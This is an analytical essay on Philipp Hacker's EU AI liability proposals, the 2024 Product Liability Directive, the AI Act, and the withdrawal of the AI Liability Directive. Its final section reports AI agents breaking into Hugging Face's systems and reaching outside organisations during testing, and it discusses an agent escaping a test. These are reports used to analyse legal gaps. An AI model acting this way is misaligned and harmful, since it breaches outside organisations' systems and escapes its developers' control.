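Hacker gives three reasons for truly strict liability. First, it affects how much of an activity firms undertake. A careful firm pays nothing under a fault rule for the accidents its products cause, however many it sells, whereas strict liability makes it pay for each accident and so weigh the harm from additional sales. Second, courts would not have to decide whether a complex system was defective or a firm careless, which is expensive and easy to get wrong, and they would not have to wait for technical standards. Third, he thinks those who profit from a product should bear its costs.

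One objection is that strict liability would deter innovation, and the cancer detector shows how it could. Its manufacturer would owe €50 million for the 500 missed tumours. Doctors reading the same scans would miss 1,000, but the hospital would pay only for misses caused by carelessness. If those were one in five, it would owe €20 million. The detector would be safer but carry higher liability costs, so hospitals might keep using doctors. Hacker's point about activity would then count against him, since using the detector less would mean more missed tumours.

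Caps and subsidised insurance would reduce what the manufacturer pays. But in this example, the detector would be cheaper on liability costs alone only if the cap were below €20 million in total, and patients would then bear the rest of the loss. That conflicts with Hacker's argument that strict liability makes firms pay for all the harm they cause. He does not say how high the cap should be.

Strict liability does have an advantage over the defect test here. The manufacturer would pay even for misses that no existing design could prevent, so it would have a reason to look for a better one. Whether this outweighs the deterrent effect is an empirical question. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, a study for the European Parliament, Hacker (2024) criticised the Commission for an abridged analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability, though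 he had not estimated them in the earlier paper either. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in 2024 he kept the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate harm and acknowledged that easier compensation might come at the expense of innovation.

Gerhard Wagner objects that liability for pure economic loss could grow without limit. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Wagner thinks that even a general negligence rule for such losses would go too far, and that strict liability would be unacceptable.

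Hacker replies that his scheme would rarely combine strict liability with compensation for pure economic loss. It would do so only for prohibited AI and for illegitimate-harm, high-risk systems that mainly cause financial harm. The harm caused by cars and medical AI is mainly injury, while credit scoring, insurance and recruitment are legitimate-harm uses. He concludes that the combination would affect none of the major high-risk categories in the economy. Where it did apply, caps would limit liability.

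This answers the objection to strict liability, but mostly because it leaves the combination with almost nothing to cover. It is hard to think of a lawful high-risk system that causes mainly financial loss but is supposed to harm nobody. Hacker's reply also does not answer Wagner's objection to negligence. A lender would be liable for pure economic loss under a presumption of fault, which is harsher than an ordinary negligence rule. Allowing claims only from the person the system assessed would remove much of the problem.

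### Safe harbours and a compensation fund

Hacker would ideally make firms liable only when they broke the AI Act, so that they had one set of rules to follow. But he thinks the Act leaves out too many risks for this to work. He therefore argues that breaking the Act should be enough to establish a defect or a breach of duty, but that a firm that complied with it could still be liable.

To give firms more certainty, Hacker proposes turning the AI Act's vague requirements into numbers. Technical standards would define a green zone where courts presume compliance, a red zone where they presume a breach, and a grey zone in between. In his example, a recruitment tool with accuracy above 80% and an F1 score above 0.8 would count as accurate enough. The F1 score is twice the number of correct selections, divided by the sum of that figure, the number of wrong selections and the number of wrong rejections.

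A hiring tool could pass both tests and still reject most qualified women. For example, 900 men and 100 women might apply for jobs, with half of each group qualified. The tool selects 405 of the 450 qualified men but only 10 of the 50 qualified women, and it wrongly selects 45 men and 5 women. Its accuracy is 86.5% and its F1 score is 0.86, although it rejects 80% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. Hacker wants separate thresholds for discrimination, and the example shows why they are necessary. Measuring accuracy also requires someone to decide who was qualified, and Hacker says that no "true" index of job performance exists.

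Hacker proposes an EU-wide fund to compensate victims who lose only because of the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. He argues that this would not make manufacturers less careful, because they could not have found the defect anyway. That is true of an individual manufacturer, but what the industry can discover also depends on how much it spends on research, and the fund would give it no reason to spend more. Hacker does not say who would pay into the fund.

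### Discrimination, explanations and the environment

The EU's Court of Justice treats liability for discrimination as strict, so a court might refuse to apply the proposed AI Liability Directive's presumption of causation, which was limited to fault-based claims. Hacker wants both the presumptions and the disclosure rules to cover discrimination explicitly. In AI cases, this would override the Court's *Meister* judgment, under which people who suspect discrimination have no right to see the other side's information. He would also let courts consider discrimination when deciding whether a product was defective, although the Commission thought discrimination fell outside product liability.

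Hacker wants the EU to specify which measure of fairness applies to which use. This would help developers, but some measures conflict. A lender may be unable to give two groups both the same approval rate and the same error rates if the groups repay at different rates. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what kind of equality the law should protect, and Hacker would leave that decision to the Commission, through implementing acts.

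Hacker argues that firms should bear the consequences if they choose a model that nobody can interpret. If a court ordered a lender to show which factors drove its decisions and the model made this impossible, the court would still presume fault or a defect. This is fair to the claimant, who had no say in the choice of model, but many developers of deep learning systems would face the presumption even if they cooperated willingly. Hacker also wants the EU to specify what kind of explanation each use requires, such as which inputs mattered or what change would have altered the result. Failing to use explainable AI could count as a defect if an explanation would have made the product much safer.

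Hacker also proposes that EU law cover harm caused by unforeseeable AI outputs. Some national courts do not award compensation for objectively unforeseeable damage, but Hacker points out that, with AI, it is foreseeable that some outputs will be unforeseeable.

Hacker calls environmental harm a blind spot in AI regulation. He cites estimates that information and communication technology produces 1.8 to 3.9% of global greenhouse gas emissions, compared with about 2.5% for air traffic. He proposes that the AI Act require a sustainability impact assessment for every AI system, whatever its risk level. Developers would compare different types of model and choose the one with the smaller carbon footprint if two performed about equally well. Foundation models might do well in such a comparison, because a developer trains them once for many uses.

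Hacker would also treat the choice of a needlessly polluting model as a design defect, which is much harder to fit into liability law. A claimant has to show that the defect caused her damage, and no one can trace an injury to the extra emissions from one model. If a self-driving car hit her, the carbon footprint of its software did not cause the accident. The impact assessment avoids this difficulty because a regulator could enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue.

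## What became of the two proposals and of Hacker's amendments

Only the proposal on product liability became law. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2024, and a year later the Commission formally withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As first published, it started a day later, so neither it nor the 1985 directive covered products marketed on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so a diagnostic program first sold in November 2026 would fall under the old rules unless a later update, or the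 program's own learning, changed it so much that it counted as a new product.

### Hacker's amendments and the 2024 directive

| Subject | Hacker's amendment | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | A binding exemption for non-commercial developers; firms answer for open-source code in their products | The same |
| Evidence in understandable form | The claimant's lawyer must be able to follow it | A court may order this if the cost and effort are proportionate |
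| Disclosure before trial | A right under EU law | National law decides |
| Pure economic loss | Compensation, at least for high-risk AI | No compensation |
| Property used for work | Compensation | Compensation only if the owner also uses it privately |
| Defects nobody could have discovered | The manufacturer keeps its defence, and a fund pays the victim | The manufacturer keeps its defence, but countries may abolish it for certain products |
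| Compensation schemes | One EU-wide fund | Optional national schemes |

Lawmakers fully matched Hacker's wishes only on open-source software, which he wanted exempted in a binding article. Gerhard Wagner had wanted the same, so there is no particular reason to credit Hacker with the exemption.

The directive's rules on evidence partly meet Hacker's proposals. A firm may have to compile new documents from the information it holds, and a court can order it to present them clearly. But the firm can object that this would cost too much, and the objection gets stronger the harder a model is to explain. Hacker also wanted disclosure to cover records that a firm was legally required to keep but didn't, whereas the directive covers only what the firm has. Missing logs are a partial exception, because under recital 46 a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging functions that the law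 requires.

The final text also changed the definition of a defect, so that a product is now defective if it lacks either the safety that people are entitled to expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. This is close to Hacker's view that a breach of the AI Act should be enough to establish a defect. But under Article 10, a breach of safety rules still creates only a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer can rebut. Courts will have to work out how a manufacturer can do so when the breach itself seems to make the product defective under the new definition.

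The final text made proof easier for claimants who face a very complex product, a change Hacker had not listed. The 2022 draft would have required them to show that the product contributed to the damage before a court could presume a defect or causation. Under the final text, claimants who have excessive difficulty proving either one need only show that it is likely. They have to argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. The presumption applies only if the difficulty persists "despite the disclosure of evidence", so they may still have to pay someone to read the records first.

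Ms Smith still could not recover her eviction costs. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If losing her home caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could claim for the treatment and for income lost through the illness, but not for the eviction.

Small software firms got different help from what Hacker proposed. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into a product can agree not to recover the cost of a claim from that firm. The victim can still sue both. The manufacturer bears the cost of this relief, whereas Hacker's three-year exception would have put part of it on victims.

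The directive allows countries to go further than Hacker's amendment on undiscoverable defects. A country could, for instance, make manufacturers of medical AI pay even for defects that nobody could have found, provided that it justified the measure and notified the Commission. Unlike Hacker's compensation fund, this would give manufacturers a reason to fund research. National compensation schemes may also cover victims whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt. Under Article 8, these schemes should preferably be "not funded by public revenue", though recital 41 lets each country choose how to fund them.

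Countries also remain free to impose liability on grounds other than a defect. A country could therefore make a robotaxi company liable without fault, as Hacker wants, without waiting for the EU.

### What changed in the AI Act

The final AI Act of June 2024 resolved some of Hacker's complaints. He had wanted emotion recognition on the high-risk list. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other uses as high-risk. But autonomous vehicles remain outside the Act's core duties, and the only insurance models on the high-risk list are those for life and health insurance.

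Lawmakers also dropped the Council's plan to extend the high-risk rules to almost any general-purpose model. Providers of these models instead have separate duties, such as documentation. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including testing the models and reducing the risks they pose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker had called this kind of restriction sensible, because a developer cannot map the dangers of every conceivable use of its model.

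His premise that the AI Act gives individuals no rights is no longer accurate either. Article 86 lets someone significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system ask the firm that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a clerk takes the final decision, whereas the help in the proposed AI Liability Directive would not have applied. But an explanation from the bank would not give Ms Smith compensation or access to SmartView's training data.

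Some of the documents the AI Act newly requires would be useful in court. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, firms must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The proposed AI Liability Directive could have given a rejected borrower access to that assessment, but the 2024 Product Liability Directive does not cover the borrower's kind of loss.

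Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus had delayed these duties, a core part of the Act. From 9 December 2026, a person injured by a high-risk system can sue under the new product rules. But until the duties apply, a developer cannot breach them, so she cannot have a defect presumed because the developer ignored the Act's requirements on training data or human oversight. She can still rely on other safety law, an obvious malfunction or a refusal to disclose evidence.

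The delay may still affect claims after the duties start. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, while product liability claims can arise for ten years after a sale. The delay also weakens Hacker's argument that his presumptions would add little paperwork because the AI Act already requires the records. It would have weakened the proposed AI Liability Directive more than the product liability rules, because the directive's presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended entirely on breaches of these duties.

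### Hacker's study for the Parliament

Work on the proposed AI Liability Directive stopped while lawmakers finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission sent out a version that used the Act's final wording. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had meanwhile asked for a second impact assessment, which the Parliament's research service published on 19 September. Hacker, who had already published 51 recommendations on the subject, wrote the assessment as an external author.

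The study kept many of Hacker's earlier recommendations, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, which describes it in detail. Hacker again wanted evidence in a form that non-experts could understand, and a lower threshold for disclosure unless the claimant was a competitor. He repeated that the AI Act's risk categories overlook dangers to individuals. For prohibited AI, he proposed either strict liability or presumptions of fault and causation that the defendant could not rebut.

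Hacker was more cautious than before about strict liability for high-risk systems. He weighed its benefits against the risks that firms would withhold useful AI and that people would bring vexatious claims over immaterial harm. MediaLaws complains that he did not say how to balance them, which is a fair criticism because the study was meant to help legislators choose.

Hacker changed his position on general-purpose AI more clearly. He had argued that the high-risk rules should apply to a foundation model only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose. He now proposed a category of "high-impact" systems that would include general-purpose AI. Courts could order disclosure about these systems, and would presume causation if a provider had broken the AI Act's rules on testing models and reducing systemic risks. MediaLaws objects that providers cannot foresee every use, and Hacker had made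 much the same objection to the Parliament's draft of the AI Act. The objection is weaker here, because the presumption would apply only after a breach, and only providers of the most powerful models have these duties.

Hacker still wanted a regulation instead of a directive, but the Parliament had by then approved the new product liability rules, so merging the two proposals was no longer realistic. He suggested turning the AI Liability Directive into a regulation on all software that would fill the gaps the product rules left, including discrimination, pure economic loss and damage to property used for work. Covering all software would spare courts from deciding whether a program counts as AI, but developers of ordinary software would have less guidance on how to avoid liability because they have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties.

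### The withdrawal

Governments had little enthusiasm for the proposal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent and unsure why the EU needed it once the product rules covered software. In October 2024 Hungary, which then chaired the Council, circulated significant changes. According to MediaLaws, France, Italy and Denmark still objected in November. The objections included a demand for complete withdrawal and a complaint that the text was too complex for victims.

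The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pushed hard for withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify the rules for business. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully invested in defending it.

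The best argument for the Commission is that it had worked for more than two years on a text that few governments wanted, and that firms already had to adapt to the AI Act and new product rules. But "no foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, as the Parliament had not yet voted and Poland, which then chaired the Council, had expressed interest in continuing.

Virkkunen also argued that a directive would have led to different rules in different countries. Hacker had made the same argument in 2022, but he wanted a regulation instead. Without either a directive or a regulation, a rejected borrower's chances depend on 27 national laws with no common rules on evidence, the fragmentation the Commission had set out to reduce. Simplifying the rules also doesn't require giving up on liability. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) made their own suggestions for the AI Act's prohibitions and its rules for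 high-risk providers in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*.

The Parliament's internal market committee sided with the Commission in May 2025, calling the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asking the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. One can sensibly argue that the directive was premature, because neither the new product rules nor most of the AI Act applied yet, so nobody could know how victims would fare under them. But the product rules exclude some losses outright, and experience with the rules will not help with those.

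In July 2024, Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, had worried about overlaps with the product rules but thought they left enough "loopholes" to justify a second law. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* reports that other lawmakers feared the lack of a common framework for civil claims after the announcement. Coulter (2025), in *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*, quotes a leading lawmaker who thought the decision would "only benefit Big Tech". This is plausible, since large companies can afford lawyers in every member state and small ones cannot. But small AI firms would also have been defendants under the directive, and some of them welcomed its withdrawal.

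Other critics had thought the proposal too weak to be worth much regret. Sandra Wachter (2024), a legal scholar at Oxford, argued that technology companies and member states had successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act, leaving too much to self-regulation. She found similar weaknesses in the two liability proposals, which concentrated on material damage and neglected harms such as bias and financial loss. Her criticism is close to Hacker's "paper tiger" objection, although the two critiques are not entirely independent, since each scholar thanks the other for comments. Her point about self-regulation also creates a difficulty for Hacker's safe harbours, because if industry has a large say in the technical standards, it helps decide what counts as a defect.

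Bertolini went further in the July 2025 study for the Parliament. He considered the withdrawn proposal worse than no legislation, but also warned that its withdrawal would fragment the law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Hacker had thought the AI proposal better than nothing, and Ms Smith's claim against SmartView supports his view. Bertolini does share Hacker's doubts about whether product liability is really strict. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* reports his finding that even the 2024 directive keeps a fault-based structure.

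### The dispute in October 2026

Incidents involving AI agents brought the subject back. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission began looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents had reached external organisations, reportedly during testing. At a summit in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the Parliament disagreed and thought the incidents had exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments.

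The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then split over the question in a plenary debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Her own side is divided, since Voss has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act.

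Kokalari's answer is limited even if the Act works well. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but a fine does not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged.

Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable, but her demand to cover testing is more important. The 2024 directive already treats AI much like the charger when it causes injuries or damages private property. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it would not help Hugging Face. It also exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service, so it could exclude even a private person harmed by a model still in testing.

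Agius Saliba's proposal would bring back the text that Hacker called half-hearted. That text would at least let companies sue, since it covered anyone with a fault-based claim under national law. But it allowed disclosure orders only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent that breaks into a computer network is not clearly high-risk. If it isn't, the victim would have to prove what the developer did wrong without a right under the directive to see the developer's logs.

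Hacker's 2024 proposal for "high-impact" systems fits the case better. It would give the victim access to the logs and presume causation if OpenAI had broken its existing duties to test the model and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a partly similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Both would cover powerful models based on what they can do, whereas Hacker's original scheme started from how they were used. An agent that escapes from a test would have been hard to place in that scheme because it causes harm that it should never cause, like a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, but nobody has yet put it to a high-risk use.
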